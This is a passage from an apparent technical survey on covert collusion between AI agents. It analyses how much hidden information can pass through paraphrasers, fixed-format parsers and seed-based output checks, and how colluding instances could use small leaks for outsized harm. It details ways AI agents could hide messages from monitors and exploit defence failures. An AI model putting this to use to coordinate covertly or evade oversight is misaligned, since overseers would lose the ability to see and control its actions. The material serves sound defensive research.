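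### The meaning-entropy bound

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) model writing a message as two steps. The sender first picks a meaning and then picks words for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and replaces the words. Motwani and colleagues prove that a hidden channel through such a paraphraser has a capacity of at most the entropy of the meaning.

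Their brief proof does not fully specify what "ideal" requires. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, gives an explicit definition, in which the new text depends on the old one only through its meaning and the paraphraser never sees the secret. The bound then follows from the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a message cannot add information about where it came from.

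Let X be the secret, Z the meaning that A picks, and Y the rewritten text that B receives. We can split the information that Z and Y together give about X in two ways:

I(X; Z, Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y).

The term I(X; Y | Z) is zero, because the rewritten text reveals nothing about the secret beyond what its meaning reveals. The term I(X; Z | Y) cannot be negative. Therefore

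I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z),

where the last step holds because a quantity cannot reveal more than its own entropy. A's original wording doesn't appear anywhere in the proof, so the bound holds for every code that A and B might use. A secret key shared in advance doesn't help them either, provided that the paraphraser's random choices are independent of the key.

Suppose A may report any of four facts, all equally likely, and can word each in 1,024 ways. A then has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 possible messages, so one message can carry 12 bits, 2 through its meaning and 10 through its wording. An ideal paraphraser removes the 10 bits in the wording and leaves at most 2. If the safe has 4,096 equally likely codes, B can always open it without the paraphraser. With the paraphraser, the message can direct B to one of at most four codes, so B opens the safe with probability at most 4/4,096, or 1 in 1,024.

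The bound applies to each message separately. Schroeder de Witt multiplies a channel's capacity by the number of messages to bound the total leak. Six reports of 2 bits each could therefore give B the whole 12-bit code, if B remembers them.

### Choices of meaning

The bound uses the entropy of the meanings A picks when it is colluding. Suppose honest reports contain the four facts with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, but a colluding sender can use all four facts equally often and send 2 bits. Unless the system enforces the honest frequencies, the safe figure is log₂ C, where C is the number of meanings A may send. An ideal paraphraser reduces M to 1 in the earlier limit of log₂(C × M) bits per output and leaves C unchanged.

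In real messages, C can be very large. If A may include an arbitrary 20-digit number, that number alone can carry about 66 bits, and a paraphraser that keeps all figures passes those bits on. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) suggests stronger rewriting that would replace such a number with a random one if nothing in the context determines it. This works only if the receiver has no legitimate need for the original number.

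An overseer can also reduce C by rejecting reports that the task does not call for, but it may not know enough to do so. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent whose order of work depends on events the overseer can't see. The overseer then can't tell whether the agent chose what to report because of its work or to send a signal. If the paraphraser changed the meaning of a report as a precaution, the two agents could end up with conflicting records of what happened.

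### When the new wording depends on the old

The proof also fails if A's wording affects the rewritten text in any way other than through its meaning. If a paraphraser keeps short messages short and long messages long, A can use length to send one more bit, and the limit in the example rises from 2 bits to 3. More generally, if B can still tell K classes of wording apart for each meaning, the limit is log₂(C × K) bits.

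Occasional failures also matter, even when they add little to the average. Suppose the paraphraser returns the text unchanged one time in 20, at random, and otherwise works perfectly. The average is then at most 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.5 bits per message, compared with 2 for an ideal paraphraser. But B can open the safe with 4,096 codes about 5% of the time, roughly fifty times as often as with an ideal paraphraser.

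*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for outgoing messages that has several stages, one of which uses a language model to rewrite the text. If that model is unavailable, the stage is designed to pass the text on unchanged so that messages are not held up. An analyst would have to treat such an outage as a period without paraphrasing.

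Sheffield and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing a paraphraser. A weak model may miss hidden content, while a strong one, such as another copy of the sender, may collude with the sender. In the second case, the proof's assumption of independence is unjustified, and the paraphraser should be counted as part of the coalition.

### The 2023 estimate

The best-known figure for real paraphrasers comes from Roger and Greenblatt's *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). They wrote programs that hid random bit strings in language models' answers to 256 open-ended instructions and 254 maths questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo then rewrote each answer, and they tried to recover the string with a decoder. After rewriting, almost every scheme carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 200-character code comment would carry about 0.6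 bits. Without paraphrasing, the estimate of three bits per token gave 150 bits for a comment of about that length.

Roger and Greenblatt counted only strings that the decoder recovered perfectly. If an n-bit string arrives intact with frequency f and is otherwise completely scrambled, the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)),

which is close to fn for long strings. A 30-bit string that arrives intact one time in 20 gives about 1.2 bits, although in those cases the receiver has all 30. The formula gives no credit for partly recovered strings, so it underestimates the true capacity. Two other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

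Roger and Greenblatt treated their estimate as an upper bound on how much language models could hide, assuming that the models could not hide more than their programs did. The assumption was reasonable in 2023, since the programs could call GPT-4 and use methods that the models of the time would have struggled to carry out unaided. But nobody has proved it, and Roger and Greenblatt warned that advanced models might find better schemes after long training.

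They also argue that more capable paraphrasers may not solve the problem. Suppose the paraphraser and the receiver can each spot an n-bit hidden message a fraction q of the time, independently of each other. The message gets through when the receiver spots it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q). For 30 bits, this is 7.5 bits if q is 1/2, and still 2.7 bits if q is 9/10. If the paraphraser is a copy of the receiver, they will probably notice and miss the same things, which lowers the capacity. This benefit of using a copy has to be weighed against the risk that the copy colludes.

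### Later measurements

In a 2025 experiment, Mathew and colleagues optimised one-bit signals to survive paraphrasing. According to Denamganaï, receivers still read the bit correctly more than 90% of the time on the same kind of maths questions that Roger and Greenblatt used. The two results are compatible, since 3 bits per kilobyte is enough for one fairly reliable bit in most answers. For a safe with two codes, that would raise B's chance from 1/2 to over 9/10.

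Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested how well paraphrasing removes signals known to be present. They fine-tuned a language model to hide a one-bit signal in summaries of loan applications, and to make loan decisions from those summaries. The right decision depended on a fact about the applicant that the summaries did not openly mention. Without this fact, a reader could be right only about 70% of the time, but the trained reader was always right on the original summaries.

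The same base model then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each of six signals, using a mild prompt to keep every detail and an aggressive one to disrupt any possible hidden signal. The table gives the reader's accuracy for the four signals in formatting or wording, averaged over three training runs.

| Planted signal | Original text | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first signal | 100% | 100% | 61% |
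| Formatting, second signal | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first signal | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second signal | 100% | 50% | 52% |

Signals carried by a message's content can survive rewriting, as the bound allows.

The low scores do not prove that rewriting removed the signal. A reader that is right 38% of the time could reverse its answers and be right 62% of the time, so some signal remains. Even a score of 50% shows only that this reader failed to find a signal. It had learnt from the original summaries, and a reader trained on rewritten ones might detect traces that it missed.

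*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing the messages of model pairs that already communicated covertly cut their recovery of a secret with four possible values from 98.8% to 45%, where guessing would give 25%. Three pairs that learned to communicate with the paraphraser in place from the start reached 75% to 87.5%. Measured as the improvement in a single guess, 45% is about 0.85 bits and 87.5% is about 1.8 bits, out of a possible 2. Three pairs are a small sample, but they show that a test on an established code can greatly underestimate what a pair could learn to send.

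Training creates a similar problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model trained with a paraphraser might learn encodings that pass through it. It suggests adding the paraphraser only at deployment, or training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one. Both precautions work only if the encodings learned in training do not survive the paraphraser used at deployment. An ideal paraphraser would need neither precaution, because the bound holds however the sender was trained.

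### Rewording as a test

Paraphrasing can also help show whether a receiver is using a code. Denamganaï recorded simulated markets in which AI agents traded and sent each other messages, then replayed an agent's decisions with the other agent's message reworded. Denamganaï ran the same test on an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the private instructions. When the experimenter had given two sellers a code, rewording changed the receiving seller's actions by 0.59 more than the outsider's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In markets without a code, the difference was between −0.10 and −0.01.

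This shows that a particular receiver responds to wording that means nothing to an outsider. It does not measure capacity, and a result near zero would not rule out a code that nobody used during the test. If all copies of one model share a convention through their weights, the outsider may also respond to it, which would shrink the difference between its response and the receiver's.

Metere measured how much hidden information survived his filter by estimating the mutual information between the bits hidden in a message and the bits recovered from it, with a correction for small samples. He tested fifteen encoders across text, images and sound, and only one, an image encoder, still carried information after filtering. The estimates of zero for the other fourteen apply only to those encoders, and they are weak evidence about paraphrasing alone because he tested the filter as a whole.

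### What rewriting costs

In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, rewriting lowered the quality score by 8% on the open-ended instructions and by very little on the maths questions. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time. Sheffield and colleagues expect frequent rewriting of a model's reasoning to be much more expensive, because the model can no longer reuse its stored calculations for the earlier text.

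Aggressive rewriting also damages content. Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 600 summaries with their paraphrases. It judged that the mild prompt preserved the relevant content in 97% of cases and that the aggressive prompt degraded it in 16%. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742. On summaries without any hidden signal, the accuracy of loan decisions fell only from 69% to 66%. But the share of bad applications that the reader rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because the rewriting tended to blur the figures that counted against an applicant.

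Denamganaï's paraphrases preserved meaning better. The meaning was judged intact in all 80 of the first set and 151 of the 160 in the second. However, the judge was the same model that wrote the paraphrases, and in an earlier check it had recognised only 81% of the pairs that had the same meaning.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to make hidden content readable to outsiders while keeping it useful to the model that wrote it. In a task about tracking coin flips, the paraphraser nearly closed the gap between what the model and an outsider could learn from the text. But B still learns as much from the text as before, so using such a paraphraser is no reason to assume a smaller channel from A to B.

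### The number a modeller may enter

An analyst can use a measured rate to refute a claim of collusion resistance. Suppose the claim is that A and B can open a safe with four codes at most 60% of the time. If they can do as well through the paraphraser as the best pair in Dineen and colleagues' experiment, they will succeed 87.5% of the time, and the claim is false. A low measured rate cannot prove the claim, because untested codes might carry more. Entering 3 bits per kilobyte as the capacity of a paraphrased channel would therefore treat the best result from the tested codes as a limit on all codes.

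For a proof, the analyst may enter log₂ C bits per message if the rewritten text depends only on the meaning. If B can still distinguish K classes of wording, the figure is log₂(C × K). If the paraphraser fails with probability at most ε on any message, and p is the pair's best chance of success with C distinguishable messages, their chance with one message is at most

ε + (1 − ε)p.

This is a worst case, in which every failure lets A and B succeed.

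The value of ε has to hold for every message that A could write, so tests on sample messages do not establish it. In Denamganaï's second set, rewriting removed the feature that carried the code in all 160 cases. For randomly drawn messages of the same kind, this would support a failure rate of at most 1.9%, with 95% confidence. But A chooses its messages. If one wording in 100 always survives rewriting, a test on random messages finds a failure rate of 1%, but if A knows which wordings survive, it can use only those, and rewriting will fail every time.

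Sheffield and colleagues point out a related gap in behavioural tests. A model that performs equally well when its reasoning is strongly paraphrased might still use a hidden signal on rare occasions when the stakes are high.

None of these experiments establishes a suitable ε or K for free text rewritten by a language model. Without such a value, the analyst has to assume that the original wording may get through. In the example with four meanings and 1,024 wordings each, the analyst therefore enters 12 bits, the same as without a paraphraser.

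## Fixed-format output and checks on generation

When a language model rewrites messages, nobody can yet prove how much of the original wording survives. Two other defences let an analyst calculate a limit on the leak. The first replaces every message with a fixed form, and the second checks that a text is what the model should have generated from its input. Both interfere with the channel, which takes more work than only observing it, but an observer cannot in general infer the size of the leak from the messages alone, even with perfect statistics.

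### What an observer can infer

Pandey and colleagues studied an auditor who watches one round of communication and knows a great deal about it. The auditor knows how often each private state of the sender occurs, how an honest sender would behave, what the receiver does with each message, and the exact probability of every message the actual sender emits. The only thing missing is a trusted record of which private state lay behind which message. If the private states have the distribution μ and the messages the distribution β, the leak can be anything in the interval

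[0, G(μ, β)],

where G is the largest mutual information that any way of pairing states with messages can produce while keeping both distributions the same. Pandey and colleagues proved that every value in this interval is possible, so no cleverer analysis of the same data could narrow it.

The overseer can't work out how two sets of items match up from their frequencies alone. Suppose that the safe has four equally likely codes and the overseer sees each of four wordings a quarter of the time. If the wordings are unrelated to the codes, B learns nothing, but if each wording goes with a different code, B learns 2 bits. The overseer's counts are the same in both cases. The overseer can tell from the counts how much leaks only if the private state or the message has just one possible value, because then nothing can leak.

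Watching the receiver's actions as well as the messages adds no information, because the actions depend only on the messages. Knowing the correct answer to the sender's task may not help either. In one exact example, a sender has to report one of 16 equally likely routes and also knows a private bit. Two such senders produce identical statistics for correct routes, messages and actions, but one sender's messages reveal 4 bits, all about the route, while the other's reveal 5, including the private bit.

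The auditor also cannot treat each round separately and add up the results. For a fair private bit and two messages that occur two thirds and one third of the time, the upper end of the interval is 0.459 bits. For two independent such rounds, it is 1.394 bits if the sender knows both private bits in advance, more than twice the single-round value.

A developer who runs both instances is better placed than this auditor because they can log A's inputs together with its outputs. Exact statistics for these pairs would determine the leak. But if A reads long files that never repeat, the log contains only one output per input, far too few to estimate how outputs depend on inputs. Pandey and colleagues also show that even exact paired statistics can fail to reveal a signal if the sender and receiver share a secret key. In experiments by Dineen and colleagues, some pairs of agents learned to pass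 on a confidential finding even though a monitor read every message.

### The canonical interface

A message with K possible forms can carry at most log₂ K bits, so a defender who restricts the messages can limit how much information they carry without knowing how the sender behaves.

In Pandey and colleagues' incident-routing task, a trusted parser processes the sender's three lines (domain, severity and summary) as follows.

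1. It looks for exactly one line that gives the domain and exactly one that gives the severity, and ignores spaces around the values.
2. It accepts only the four domains and four severities on its list, which makes 16 possible routes.
3. If both values are valid, it passes on two lines with the domain and severity in a fixed spelling.
4. If anything is missing, duplicated or invalid, it passes on the single word REJECT.

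The parser has no access to the incident record, so it can't correct a wrong route. Running it on its own output changes nothing, so the receiver, which uses the same parser, makes the same decisions as before, including the mistakes. Pandey and colleagues confirmed this in all 57,344 of their comparisons.

They then proved a much tighter limit for a sender that mostly does its job. Let R be the correct route, C the message after parsing, and X a private attribute that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the route. Let ε be the routing-error rate, meaning the share of messages that the parser turns into a wrong route or a rejection. Then

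I(X; C | R) ≤ 2ε,

where the left side is the information that the message adds about X for somebody who already knows the correct route.

The error rate limits how well anyone can guess X from the parsed message. Any method of guessing X would be right exactly half the time if applied to the correct route, because that route is unrelated to X. The parsed message differs from the correct route in only a fraction ε of cases, so the method's success rate on the parsed message is between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. This holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, because the same argument works for each possible value of the key.

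In the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, parsing cut the decoder's recovery of the private bit from 100% to 49.95%. The proof covers every decoder, not just the one tested. Because the sender misrouted 115 of the 8,192 messages (1.40%), the parsed messages carried at most about 0.028 bits of information about the private bit, and no decoder could have been right more than 51.40% of the time in these rounds. Allowing for chance in the sample, Pandey and colleagues put the misrouting rate at no more than 1.64% with 95% confidence, which raises the limit on information to 0.033 bits.

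This figure applies to a single balanced bit. For everything else that the sender knows besides the route, the limit is

h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1),

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With 17 forms and the same error rate, this comes to 0.163 bits per message, about six times as much.

### What a wrong report buys

The parser doesn't limit the error rate ε. A sender that is willing to fail at its task can choose any of the 17 outputs regardless of the record, so each message can carry log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. This equals the limit of log₂ C for an ideal paraphraser with C = 17 meanings, but here a short program enforces it. An analyst has to use 4.09 bits rather than the smaller figures unless something else in the system keeps ε low.

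A game can express this condition directly. Suppose the parser in the safe example lets through four reports: "locked", "open", "unknown" and "REJECT". The safe is locked, so only the first is correct. If nobody acts on incorrect reports, A can use a different one for each code and B will always open the safe. Now let the state of the game count A's incorrect reports, and label a state "exceeded" once there have been more than e of them. The formula

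⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ (¬exceeded U harm),

where U means "until", states that A and B can force harm before A exceeds its allowance. With e = 0, it is false, because A has to send "locked" whatever the code is. With e = 1, it is true. The analyst can thus prove that the pair cannot force harm without at least one incorrect report, which is a weaker claim than collusion resistance but may be enough if an overseer catches every such report in time.

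If A's single report may be incorrect with probability at most ε, B's best chance of typing the right code is 1/4 + ε, up to a maximum of 1. As with the private bit, only an incorrect report can improve on a guess. An error rate of 1.40% raises the chance from 25% to 26.4%. A has to report incorrectly a quarter of the time to raise it to 50%, and three quarters of the time to raise it to 100%.

Even a low error rate can let A send B a useful amount of information over a long run. Suppose A sends 100 reports through the interface with 17 forms and gets at most one wrong. The error can be in any of the 100 reports and take any of 16 wrong forms, so counting the case of no error, there are 1,601 possible patterns, or about 10.6 bits. If B remembers all the reports and can work out what the correct ones would have been, a 1% error rate could be enough to identify one code out of 1,601. A safe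 design therefore needs a limit on the total number of errors before B's last chance to act, and an overseer who can establish the correct answers by then. If the correct routes become known only the next day, the overseer can still punish the errors, but it will be too late to prevent the harm.

### Tasks without a safe fixed answer

Incident routing suits this method unusually well, because the receiver needs only one item from a short list. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, tested a more flexible interface. An application's developers list possible disclosures for each kind of request, from a full explanation to a bare receipt. A program picks the least revealing one that still lets the receiver do its job. A monitor then enforces rules about who may receive, forward, log or store the message, and for how long.

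A restricted interface doesn't always make agents worse at their work. In 600 runs of multi-agent tasks with three small language models, agents succeeded 56.7% of the time with the restricted interface and 37.3% when they shared information freely. The drawback appeared in a second test of 400 cases. The receiver could need evidence derived from private data, so some cases had no safe fixed receipt. The table shows the results.

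| Method | Task success | Cases with forbidden disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Free sharing | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| Restricted interface | 68.4% | 4.2% |
| Restricted interface with memory of past disclosures and a trusted broker | 80.4% | 1.6% |

The broker carries out the private part of the computation and returns only a permitted result. The system used the broker in 41.6% of cases, so a large part of the recovered performance came from delegating to a component that everyone has to trust.

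These disclosure rates are for ordinary agents that share too much, and a sender that wanted to signal might convey more. If A can influence which of k listed disclosures goes out, the analyst has to allow for log₂ k bits, even if each disclosure looks harmless. The rules on storage are more directly useful against collusion. When Xu and colleagues kept the message text the same, a defence that only rewrote messages allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as storing or forwarding the message, while their monitor allowed 0.4%. In the safe example, a storage rule could stop B from keeping the first of two one-bit reports until the second arrives.

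### Checking text against its seed

Many receivers need text that cannot be chosen from a preset list, such as a program or a summary of a long file. In these cases, a defender can check how the text was generated. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one using pseudorandom numbers, which it computes from a starting value called the seed. In principle, the model, the prompt and the seed determine the output.

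Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used this fact against a different threat, which is that an attacker who controls a company's servers might hide the model's weights in ordinary replies to users. Their system records every prompt, reply and seed, and the model version. A separate, trusted server then repeats the calculation for a random sample of the replies.

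The server checks each reply by feeding the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position at once without generating the reply again. For each position, it uses the recorded seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked, and compares this with the token in the reply. Processing existing text this way typically has three to ten times the throughput of generating it.

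The match is not perfect, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most probable token. In the paper's own tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when both sides used the same seed. Where tokens did not match, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

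The verifier therefore has to accept a small set of tokens at some positions. If Aₜ is the set it accepts at position t, a sender that wants to pass the check can convey at most

Σ log₂ |Aₜ|, summed over all positions t,

bits through its choice of tokens. A position with only one acceptable token contributes nothing. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens, and the verifier accepts two tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else. The sender then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible replies, or 10 bits. In the game, this number of acceptable replies takes the place of M, the number of variants open to A.

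A check without the seed leaves far more room for hidden messages, because it can test only whether the text is plausible for the model, and a vast number of texts are. Karvonen and colleagues ran a compressed version of a model and adjusted its randomness until its text was, on average, as predictable as the original's. A detector based on average predictability then did little better than chance, while the check against the seed still worked. A check against the seed would also catch most messages from a sender that picks among the model's genuine responses, as in Pandey and colleagues' experiment, as long as the sender cannot influence the seed or keep drawing new ones.

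### How much freedom remains

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which would slow theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200. They give the false alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, a rate below 1% could mean up to five false alarms in a 500-token reply, while 0.01% would mean about one in every 20 such replies.

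The factor of 200 assumes an attacker who could otherwise send any tokens, at about 16 bits each, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits per token. A covert sender whose text has to look normal starts from a lower rate. The reduction is only about 37-fold from the earlier estimate of three bits per token for messages between agents. A 500-token message could still carry up to 40 bits.

These figures are averages for ordinary prompts, and the amount of freedom depends on the text. Kezins (2026) found in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that an attacker who controls the prompts can reduce the slowdown to a factor of between 60 and 118. This is a realistic worry when AI instances write each other's prompts. A safety argument would therefore need either a limit that holds for every possible prompt or a verifier that measures the remaining freedom in each message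 and blocks messages with too much.

More reproducible computing would help more than a better threshold. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates the remaining rate at about 0.1 bits per token, which adds up to 40 megabits a second for a cluster of 200,000 chips. The paper also notes that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. If the operator logs these settings, the verifier can repeat the calculation exactly, and the remaining rate approaches zero.

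Checking a random sample is also too slow to stop collusion. Stealing a model's weights takes many messages, so a defender can miss most of them and still detect the theft. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, checking about 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one. But one message may be all B needs to open the safe, and a defender who checks a tenth of the messages will miss it nine times out of ten. Against collusion, the verifier would have to check every message from A before B receives it. Rinberg and colleagues mention holding back outgoing messages this way as a possible response.

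### When the model itself sends the signal

The check compares the output with what the model would have produced, so it can't flag anything the model itself does. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method gives no protection if a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The same applies to covert signals. The word descriptions in Shirnin and Kudelya's experiment would have passed a check against the seed, because the model itself hid the bit and nobody had tampered with the software. The check limits what a corrupted server can add to the model's output, but not how much the output depends on what the model has read.

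An analyst who relies on this check therefore has to decide what player A is. If A is a program that controls an otherwise harmless model, the sum of log₂ |Aₜ| limits its hidden choices. If A is the model, the check only guarantees that A follows the strategy in its weights, which may itself signal to B. A fixed format covers both cases, because the parser limits what gets through regardless of what produced the text.

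| | Fixed format | Check against the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits signals from tampered software | yes | yes |
| Limits signals from the model itself | yes | no |
| Information that can remain | 4.09 bits per message with 17 forms, less if errors are rare | about 0.08 bits per token for ordinary prompts |
| Must be trusted | the parser, and a source of correct answers for the tighter limit | the verifier, its copy of the model, the logs and the seeds |
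| Access to the model's weights | not needed | needed |
| Suitable receivers | those that need one of a fixed list of answers | any that read text from a model the defender can rerun |

The parser is also a smaller trusted part than the verifier. It consists of a few simple rules that a person can read in full, while the verifier has to run an entire language model. Rinberg and colleagues also require that the logs are complete, that an attacker cannot predict which messages the verifier will check, and that the verifier doesn't leak anything itself. They assume no side channels, such as timing. A parser doesn't close such channels either, so both methods need a fixed schedule for delivering messages.

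In the earlier example, one instance writes software and another checks it. A parser can restrict the checker's verdict to "accept", "reject" and a short list of reasons, but it can't restrict the software this way because there are endless correct ways to write most programs. A formatter can remove comments and standardise the layout, but the writer still chooses among different programs that do the same job. Checking the code against the seed would show that the writing model had produced it without interference. If the analyst doesn't trust that model, neither the formatter nor the seed check usefully limits what the model can communicate to the checker through the code.

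## Why a small leak can still allow full damage

A fixed format with 17 possible messages limits A to 4.09 bits per message, whatever A tries to do. That is very little if B needs a long password, but a quarter of that capacity is enough if B only needs the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem and presents it as an objection to how security engineers have used capacity since Lampson. A defender can have a correct limit on leakage and still learn nothing from it about the worst that can happen.

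### The argument, premise by premise

The argument changes Lampson's billing example in four steps.

1. The customer can't work out the bill or check it exactly. The billing routine is part of an old proprietary program, and the customer can only judge whether the amount is plausible. The exact amount can therefore carry a signal, and the customer's only remaining guarantee is a limit in bits.
2. The service and its owner can both reason, and they share knowledge about the world. Certain choices stand out to both of them, much as two people who have to meet in a strange city might both go to the main station. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point.
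3. The customer's data contain a fact that has few possible values but serious consequences, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. Both parties know that this fact matters most.
4. The owner can therefore tell what the signal is about without any explanation. The service doesn't need to use the channel to name the fact, only to give its value.

Suppose the customer's file contains 10,000 bits and the service can leak only one, or 0.01% of the file. If that bit reveals that the customer is likely to default, leaking it may do most of the damage that leaking the whole file could do.

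Schroeder de Witt accepts that this may look like ordinary data compression, and that Lampson's problem already allows for any code the two parties might use. The new concern is that the sender chooses what to keep when it compresses the data, and can base that choice on how much damage the data would do.

Ordinary programs differ less from AI instances here than Schroeder de Witt suggests. He argues that a program without strategic abilities has no reason to leak a credit score rather than an arbitrary fragment of the record. That is true of an accidental leak, but a thief who writes the program can choose the fact in advance and tell the owner which one it is. Millen described a similar danger long before language models. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high leakage rate. Yet at one bit per second, a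 512-bit encryption key, which may be the most valuable thing on the machine, can leak in under nine minutes. With AI instances, nobody has to choose the target beforehand, because A can pick it during the work and B may be able to guess what A picked.

### When a limit in bits is enough

According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity bound supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

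- the sender is not strategic;
- the parties lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both;
- the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The first two are hard to establish for copies of one language model. Shirnin and Kudelya's experiment showed that two copies can often pass on a bit without agreeing on a code, at least when both know they should try. Even if they failed to do so in a test, some harmful fact could still stand out to both. Using the formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm avoids the question by assuming the worst case, in which A and B can follow any pair of matching strategies.

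The third condition is about the system, so an analyst can calculate whether it holds. It is easy to meet when the harm requires many bits, as with a safe that has a 20-bit code. It is much harder to meet when the harm depends on a rare event. Suppose a monitor stops B from deleting a company's backups, but it is down for one hour in a hundred and only A can see when. Whether the monitor is down in a given hour has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so even a channel that carries a tenth of a bit per hour fails the condition.

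Meeting the condition may not be enough either. The channel that flips one symbol in ten has a capacity of little more than half a bit, yet it lets B open a safe with a one-bit code nine times in ten. A safety argument needs the stricter requirement that Schroeder de Witt gives elsewhere in the note, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

His further claim that a defender cannot reduce the leak to zero while keeping the system useful is too strong as a general rule. In Pandey and colleagues' incident-routing task, a sender that always gives the correct route reveals nothing through the parser about a private bit unrelated to the route, and the receiver still gets what it needs. The claim is more plausible for free text, or when the harmful fact is correlated with the correct answer.

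### What is argued and what is shown

Schroeder de Witt offers no theorem or experiment, and describes the contribution as a reinterpretation of confinement. The central claim is only that a small leak *need not* mean small harm, and the example of the safe with two codes is enough to prove it. How many real systems contain such a decisive fact, and whether AI instances would find and use it, are empirical questions.

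The note cites several studies by other researchers which found that language models tend to settle on the same salient option in coordination games. This makes the premise about shared knowledge plausible, but the studies did not test whether models with a very narrow covert channel would use it to send the most damaging fact. The note also cites preliminary work that suggests separate agents find compatible schemes more reliably when they have shared material or have interacted repeatedly.

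Schroeder de Witt's other main premise is that defenders can't find and remove every covert channel. Cryptographers have proved that some hidden messages are impossible, or computationally infeasible, to tell from ordinary text. Some of these schemes require a shared secret key, or a receiver that can model the sender's output. The proofs also cover only a monitor that reads messages without changing them. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that none of the schemes has a general guarantee against a defender who alters messages, such as by paraphrasing or reformatting them.

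The note also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already measure leaks by what an adversary gains from them. In their models, the analyst specifies what the adversary wants. Schroeder de Witt is concerned that the agents may choose the target themselves, using shared knowledge that the overseer lacks.

### The small message criterion

Engineers had noticed a related weakness of capacity as a measure much earlier. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a noiseless channel that gets slower with every use. The first bit takes one clock tick, the second takes two, the third four and the fourth eight. The long-run rate tends to zero, so the channel has zero capacity, yet four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, although it delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that.

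Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The defender uses three numbers to define a tolerable leak: the length of the message, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. The two researchers suggested stricter limits for more sensitive data but gave no method for calculating them.

One of their examples shows how disruptive it can be to stop a short message with noise. In a database, a user's update goes through only if all the other users vote for it. A program with secret data can signal 1 by voting against the update and 0 by voting for it. The system could add noise by making everyone vote against updates at random more often. If 13 other voters each refuse 10% of the time, the channel's capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt, but honest users then need almost five attempts on average to make an update.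 Even then, the program can repeat its vote ten times, and the receiver can read any successful update as 0 and ten refusals as 1. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the receiver identifies it correctly about 97% of the time.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and systems that only a high, continuous rate of leakage can compromise. Limiting the rate doesn't protect the safe, because one short message is enough to open it.

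The small message criterion fits collusion better than capacity does, because it includes a deadline and a success rate. But to apply it, the defender has to know how short a damaging message can be. A defender might tolerate two-bit messages because sending one of a safe's thousand possible codes takes about ten bits. If the instances only need to share whether the monitor is down, that limit is too high, because one bit is enough.

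### What an attacker can force

*Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (Jamroga and Tabatabaei, 2016) proposes judging a leak by what it allows an attacker to do. Its example is a bank that identifies callers by their name, date of birth, address and mother's maiden name. The first three are fairly easy to look up, so the bank relies mainly on the maiden name to keep intruders out. An intruder who knows it can change the telephone number used for password recovery, reset the password and transfer the customer's money.

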